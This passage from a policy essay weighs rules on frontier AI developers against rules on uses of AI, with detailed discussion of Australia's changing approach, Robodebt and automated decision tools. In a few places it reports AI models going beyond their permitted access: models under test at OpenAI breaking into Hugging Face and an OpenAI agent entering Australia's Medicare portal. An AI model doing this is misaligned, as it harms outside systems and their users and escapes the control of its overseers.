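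Application rules also have little effect on criminals, who do not register as deployers. The rules usually apply too late to prevent harm during development, such as when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. These weaknesses arise mostly with general-purpose models, and regulating applications has succeeded mostly with products that have a fixed task.

### Uses as the main target

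In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) favors governing AI through existing laws in each sector by default. That preference is easier to hold because Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely. But Lorica also raises a practical difficulty that applies however likely a catastrophe is. Some proposals would pause "recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. Lorica asks whether such a ban would cover a coding agent that tidies up a training program, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. A duty to evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor seems more practical to Lorica, though someone would still have to decide what counts as safe enough.

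In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, a December article for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2026) argues that managing risk in every industry that applies AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models. Howell adds that frontier developers cannot do this alone and nobody should expect them to. This is clearly right about hospitals, where managers decide whether doctors check the software's advice and what happens when the software fails. The argument supports adding rules on uses but gives no reason to drop rules on developers.

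A paper from the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, accepts that governments can regulate how people apply AI within their borders, but argues that limiting frontier development is a different and much harder project. It argues that no single government can control which capabilities exist, because the knowledge is public, computing power is for sale, and dozens of countries and hundreds of institutions are involved. The paper warns that grouping both projects under "regulating AI" makes limiting development look easier than it is.

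This is a good objection to any national law that tries to stop a capability from appearing anywhere. It is weaker against duties to test models and report incidents, because a country can impose those on companies that want to sell there. The number of institutions is also misleading, because most of them are far from the frontier.

Many supporters of frontier rules never meant them to replace rules on uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), say that regulating large developers should not be the only way to regulate AI, and they leave narrow systems aside. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball also rejects licensing frontier models the way the FDA licenses medicines. Ball argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are so varied that a single agency could hardly understand them all, and that it would hold too much power over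 the economy.

Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* gives the fullest reply to those who would regulate AI mainly by use. Leicht thinks policy should focus on AI's inputs, including the companies that build models and whoever controls data and computing power. In this view, rules on products offer no good way to weigh benefits against harms. The knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor for children can also make it a good tutor for criminals. Campaigners against scams, biological weapons and job losses will each ask for restrictions in their own field, and few people will defend the benefits that these restrictions would together reduce.

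Leicht's second argument is that responsibility can be harder to assign for AI agents than for ordinary tools. A court can usually hold either the user or the maker of a tool responsible, but an agent may work for several people at once, or act on instructions so vague that nobody could have predicted what it would do. In those cases, strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, might stop companies from offering useful agents.

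Products can also cause harm together that none causes alone. Leicht cites smartphones and social media, which some researchers blame for worsening mental health among teenagers. If they are right, no regulator could have prevented the harm by examining the first iPhone, because the harm came from the spread of many devices and services. Product rules also don't cover models that a developer uses only internally. And a company in a desperate race might break the rules and accept the penalty.

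The point about internal models is strong, and the incidents of 2026 support it. The smartphone example helps Leicht's case less, because inspecting Apple as a company in 2007 would not have revealed the effect on teenagers either. Someone would have had to study how people used the phones. The argument about trade-offs hardly applies to a loan-scoring program, since a bank can correct an unfair score without giving up much of the program's value.

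Leicht accepts that the input approach would mean "some preventable near-future harms", including scams, lost jobs and crimes that become easier to commit. The people who suffer these harms may not be the ones who gain from faster scientific progress. A right to appeal against automated decisions would protect some of those harmed without restricting what any model can do.

### Australia's change of course

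Australia's government has tried both approaches in less than three years. In January 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, announced that the government would concentrate on high-risk uses of AI. That September the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings*. According to MinterEllison's *Responsible use of AI*, the ten proposed guardrails included testing before deployment, human oversight, notices to users, a way to challenge outcomes and records that outsiders could check. The department also asked whether the guardrails should apply to all general-purpose models or only to riskier ones.

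According to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024), the government thought at the time that the existing regulatory system was not fit to respond to AI's distinct risks. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for the whole economy. ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft* reports that the committee wanted the law's list of high-risk uses to name general-purpose models, such as large language models. But a model is not a use, so on a literal reading the list would have put a chatbot that writes birthday poems in the same class as software that decides who gets bail.

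ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation of technology, opposed the guardrails in its *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024). It argued that the government should first decide what it wanted to achieve in each sector. It also doubted that more rules would raise Australians' low trust in AI, and warned that rules aimed only at AI would overlook the same risks elsewhere. The last point has some merit, since an employer can discriminate with or without software, but it supports a broader law against discrimination rather than no law at all.

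Tim Ayres replaced Husic as minister in May 2025, and the government later dropped the guardrails with almost no explanation, after two and a half years of consultation. It also spent 15 months and A$200,000 setting up a body of expert advisers, then scrapped it in February 2026. Henry Fraser, a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, describes both decisions in IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, an article first published by The Conversation.

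The government's National AI Plan relied on existing law instead. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the part of the plan about harm, leaves regulators responsible for AI in their own fields. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, for instance, oversees AI in medical devices. The plan also created an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators. Fraser considers the institute badly underfunded at A$29.9 million over four years.

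This approach was close to the UK's and had similar weaknesses. The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* calls it a "structural gamble", because some risks span privacy, competition, employment and national security. *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, from the Australian research centre ADM+S, points out that complex and partly autonomous systems make it hard to say who is legally responsible for harm. It counts at least 21 mandatory or nearly mandatory policies on the use of AI in government alone.

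The OpenAI agent's entry into the Medicare portal exposed a further weakness, because in November 2026 it was still unclear whether anyone had broken Australian law, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that a new regulator would enforce mandatory standards on frontier AI companies. The government had first proposed these Australian AI Standards in July, but its *AI in Australia's interests* was mostly about data centres' power and water use.

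Under the November plan, frontier companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to updated rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists what remains undecided, including which companies are covered, what counts as a serious risk and how quickly companies must report incidents. The government describes frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. This relative sense of "frontier" leaves out older models.

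The general guardrails would have covered a bank, an employer or a private hospital that used AI for important decisions, but the November duties would not. The Australian Government is also working on everyday uses, as its *AI Consumer safety priorities* set out in July. It plans a "digital duty of care" for technology companies and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. It is consulting on stronger privacy law and looking at shops that use personal data to set prices. Some existing plans have firm dates, such as new transparency requirements for automated decisions that begin on 10 December 2026.

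The law firm Maddocks describes Australia's approach as two-tiered, with everyday harms in one tier and new kinds of risk from autonomous or misaligned systems in the other. Australia has therefore not adopted frontier-only regulation, but its plans for regulating uses are separate projects under different ministers. Another firm, Lander & Rogers, expects businesses to have trouble seeing how the projects fit together.

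A parliamentary committee has since tried to cover both tiers. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the committee's final report, which makes 46 recommendations, none of which is law yet. The report recommends giving independent evaluators much the same access to frontier developers as employees have. It also asks the government to consider how chatbots that offer legal advice, financial advice or mental health support should sit alongside regulated professions.

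### Robodebt and the harm done by simple software

Australians who want stronger rules on everyday systems often cite Robodebt, a government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money. It compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with annual figures from the tax office. When the two did not match, it could spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and treat the result as the person's actual earnings in each fortnight.

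Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other six. Averaging that income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The student would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, and could receive a demand for repayment unless they could disprove it with old payslips. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people this way. The official inquiry, a Royal Commission, heard evidence linking the scheme to suicides.

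Robodebt was not AI in the usual sense. It did not learn from data, and a clerk with a calculator could have worked out the same averages. The EU AI Act probably would not count it as AI, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its results, and the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote. Some of the broader definitions Weitzel collected might include it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* calls the scheme algorithmic, which is accurate whether or not it counts as AI.

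Robodebt is weak evidence that AI already does grave harm. Like the British exam grades of 2020, it is a better argument for rules on automated decisions by public agencies. No compute threshold or test of dangerous capabilities would have detected the problem, and even a law on high-risk AI might not have covered it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the limits of relying on existing law. The debts it raised were already unlawful under social security law, but the scheme continued for years because the government itself was the wrongdoer and many of the people affected could not afford to challenge it. In 2023 the Royal Commission recommended a better legal framework for automated decisions, but three years later the government was only starting on it.

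Newer systems have raised similar complaints. In November 2025 the government made the Integrated Assessment Tool mandatory in aged care. It uses information that human assessors collect to classify how much funding a person qualifies for. The tool put some people in a lower class of support after they asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse, and assessors could not override it. By July 2026 the health department had received 834 requests to review the tool's decisions, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions there were. When iTnews reported on a bill to let assessors override the tool, the Senate had passed it but the lower house had not.

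A separate bill would let computers make decisions that involve discretion or judgement ("evaluative determinations") in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disability support. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, argues that the bill needs much better safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review. A frontier law would apply only if an agency used a frontier model, and even then it would address catastrophic risk rather than errors such as wrongly refusing someone a wheelchair.

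### Whether frontier rules crowd out other protection

Critics of the Bletchley summit feared that a focus on the frontier would leave less attention for harms like these. Matt Mahmoudi, of the University of Cambridge and Amnesty International, made the same complaint in 2026, saying that talk of human extinction distracts from people AI already endangers. His example was Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza. The National reports that operatives there sometimes took only 20 seconds to check a target before a strike. Neither kind of civilian rule does much about this, since the EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and the American frontier laws were not written for targeting software.

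One version of the complaint is that warnings about catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more concerned about these harms than about extinction.

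People can easily worry about two things at once, though, while a legislature has a limited number of sitting days. For that version of the complaint, the best evidence comes from places that have passed frontier laws:

- California's rules against discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect in October 2025, days after Newsom signed SB 53. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots.
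- Illinois legislators restricted the use of AI in employment decisions in 2024 and in therapy in 2025, before they passed their frontier law in 2026.
- New York's requirements for AI companions took effect in November 2025, a month before the governor signed the RAISE Act.
- The EU put rules on uses and rules on general-purpose models into a single Act.

So frontier laws do not prevent laws on uses. But legislators in these places were unusually willing to regulate technology, and we cannot know whether their laws on uses would have been stronger if frontier AI had never come up. In the EU, the Commission can already enforce the duties on general-purpose models, but it has proposed delaying those on high-risk uses. The high-risk duties depend on technical standards that were late, so the proposed delay is not clear evidence that frontier regulation crowded out regulation of uses.

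Events in Australia and Colorado count against the simplest version of the claim that a frontier focus distracts governments from regulating uses. Australia's government dropped its guardrails long before it proposed frontier duties, and replaced them with existing law and a plan for investment. Colorado's legislators delayed their law on uses without having passed a frontier law that could have distracted them. In both places, opposition to the cost of regulation or a change in political priorities is a more likely explanation.

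The evidence better supports a milder claim, that frontier risks now get faster action. The Australian government promised a regulator with financial penalties about two months after learning of the Medicare incident. But most of its July priorities for everyday harms were older projects that Fraser says it had neglected for months or years. A dramatic incident with a foreign company to blame is probably easier to act on than a slow failure inside a government department.

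Leicht fears the opposite, that rules on products will use up the political support that frontier rules need. Both sides assume that this support is scarce, but the experience of the American states suggests it is less scarce than either side thinks. Money and expertise may be scarcer. A government with a few dozen AI specialists has to decide whether they should test frontier models or help a welfare agency check its software.

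### Regulatory debt and laws organised by harm

Some critics think the choice between regulating frontier AI and regulating uses distracts from older gaps in the law. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the United States has built up a "regulatory debt" by applying laws written for other industries and purposes to new technology. They compare it to the "technical debt" programmers build up when they take shortcuts to finish software on time, which makes each new feature harder to add until someone rebuilds the foundation.

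Privacy is their main example. In 1973 a US government committee proposed that nobody should keep secret databases about people, that people should be able to see and correct their records, and that organisations should use data only for the purpose they collected it for. Congress applied these principles to federal agencies in 1974 but not to companies. Later laws covered one kind of data at a time. Congress passed a law protecting video rental records in 1988, for instance, because a reporter had obtained a Supreme Court nominee's. Developers have since trained models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, and the country still has no general privacy law.

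Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but consider them "wholly incomplete". They want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection together. They are sceptical of plans for the AI industry to regulate itself through a body like FINRA, the American stockbrokers' self-regulator. FINRA enforces securities laws passed by Congress and is overseen by a government agency, whereas an AI version would have no comparable laws to enforce and no agency overseeing it.

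The argument is a good explanation of why a safety framework for a frontier model does nothing about a data broker, but it is weaker as a plan for the next year or two. Congress has failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, and if legislators waited for a complete overhaul, frontier models might be left without rules while their capabilities grew. Legislators can pursue frontier rules and the broader overhaul separately, since a duty to report incidents does not depend on reform of the advertising market.

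Another proposal, from a legal scholar's article in Homeland Security Newswire, is to organise the law by harm. Lawmakers would start with the interests that AI can threaten, such as privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and then work out which duties would protect them across different systems and organisations. The article mentions both the break-in at Hugging Face and the death of Megan Garcia's son. Existing American laws tend to cover one technology or practice. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, covers intimate images shared without consent. A law organised by interests would be less likely to miss a new product that lawmakers hadn't listed.

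A law that sorts AI by harm would still need different duties for different cases. Both of the article's examples concern safety, but a developer prevents the first by isolating its test environment and the second by designing a chatbot that responds properly to a teenager in distress. Sorting by harm therefore helps legislators notice what they have left out more than it helps companies know what to do. The categories also depend on who draws them up. The Institute for Law & AI's six groups of harm leave out copyright disputes and environmental damage from training models, because they cover only harms from using AI.

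Australia's planned digital duty of care could become a practical test of the idea. It might require companies to prevent foreseeable harm from their services, whatever technology they use, which would cover companion chatbots without naming them. Fraser, in IDM, calls it a possible bright spot in the government's plans. The government committed to the duty in late 2024 but had not passed the law by July 2026.
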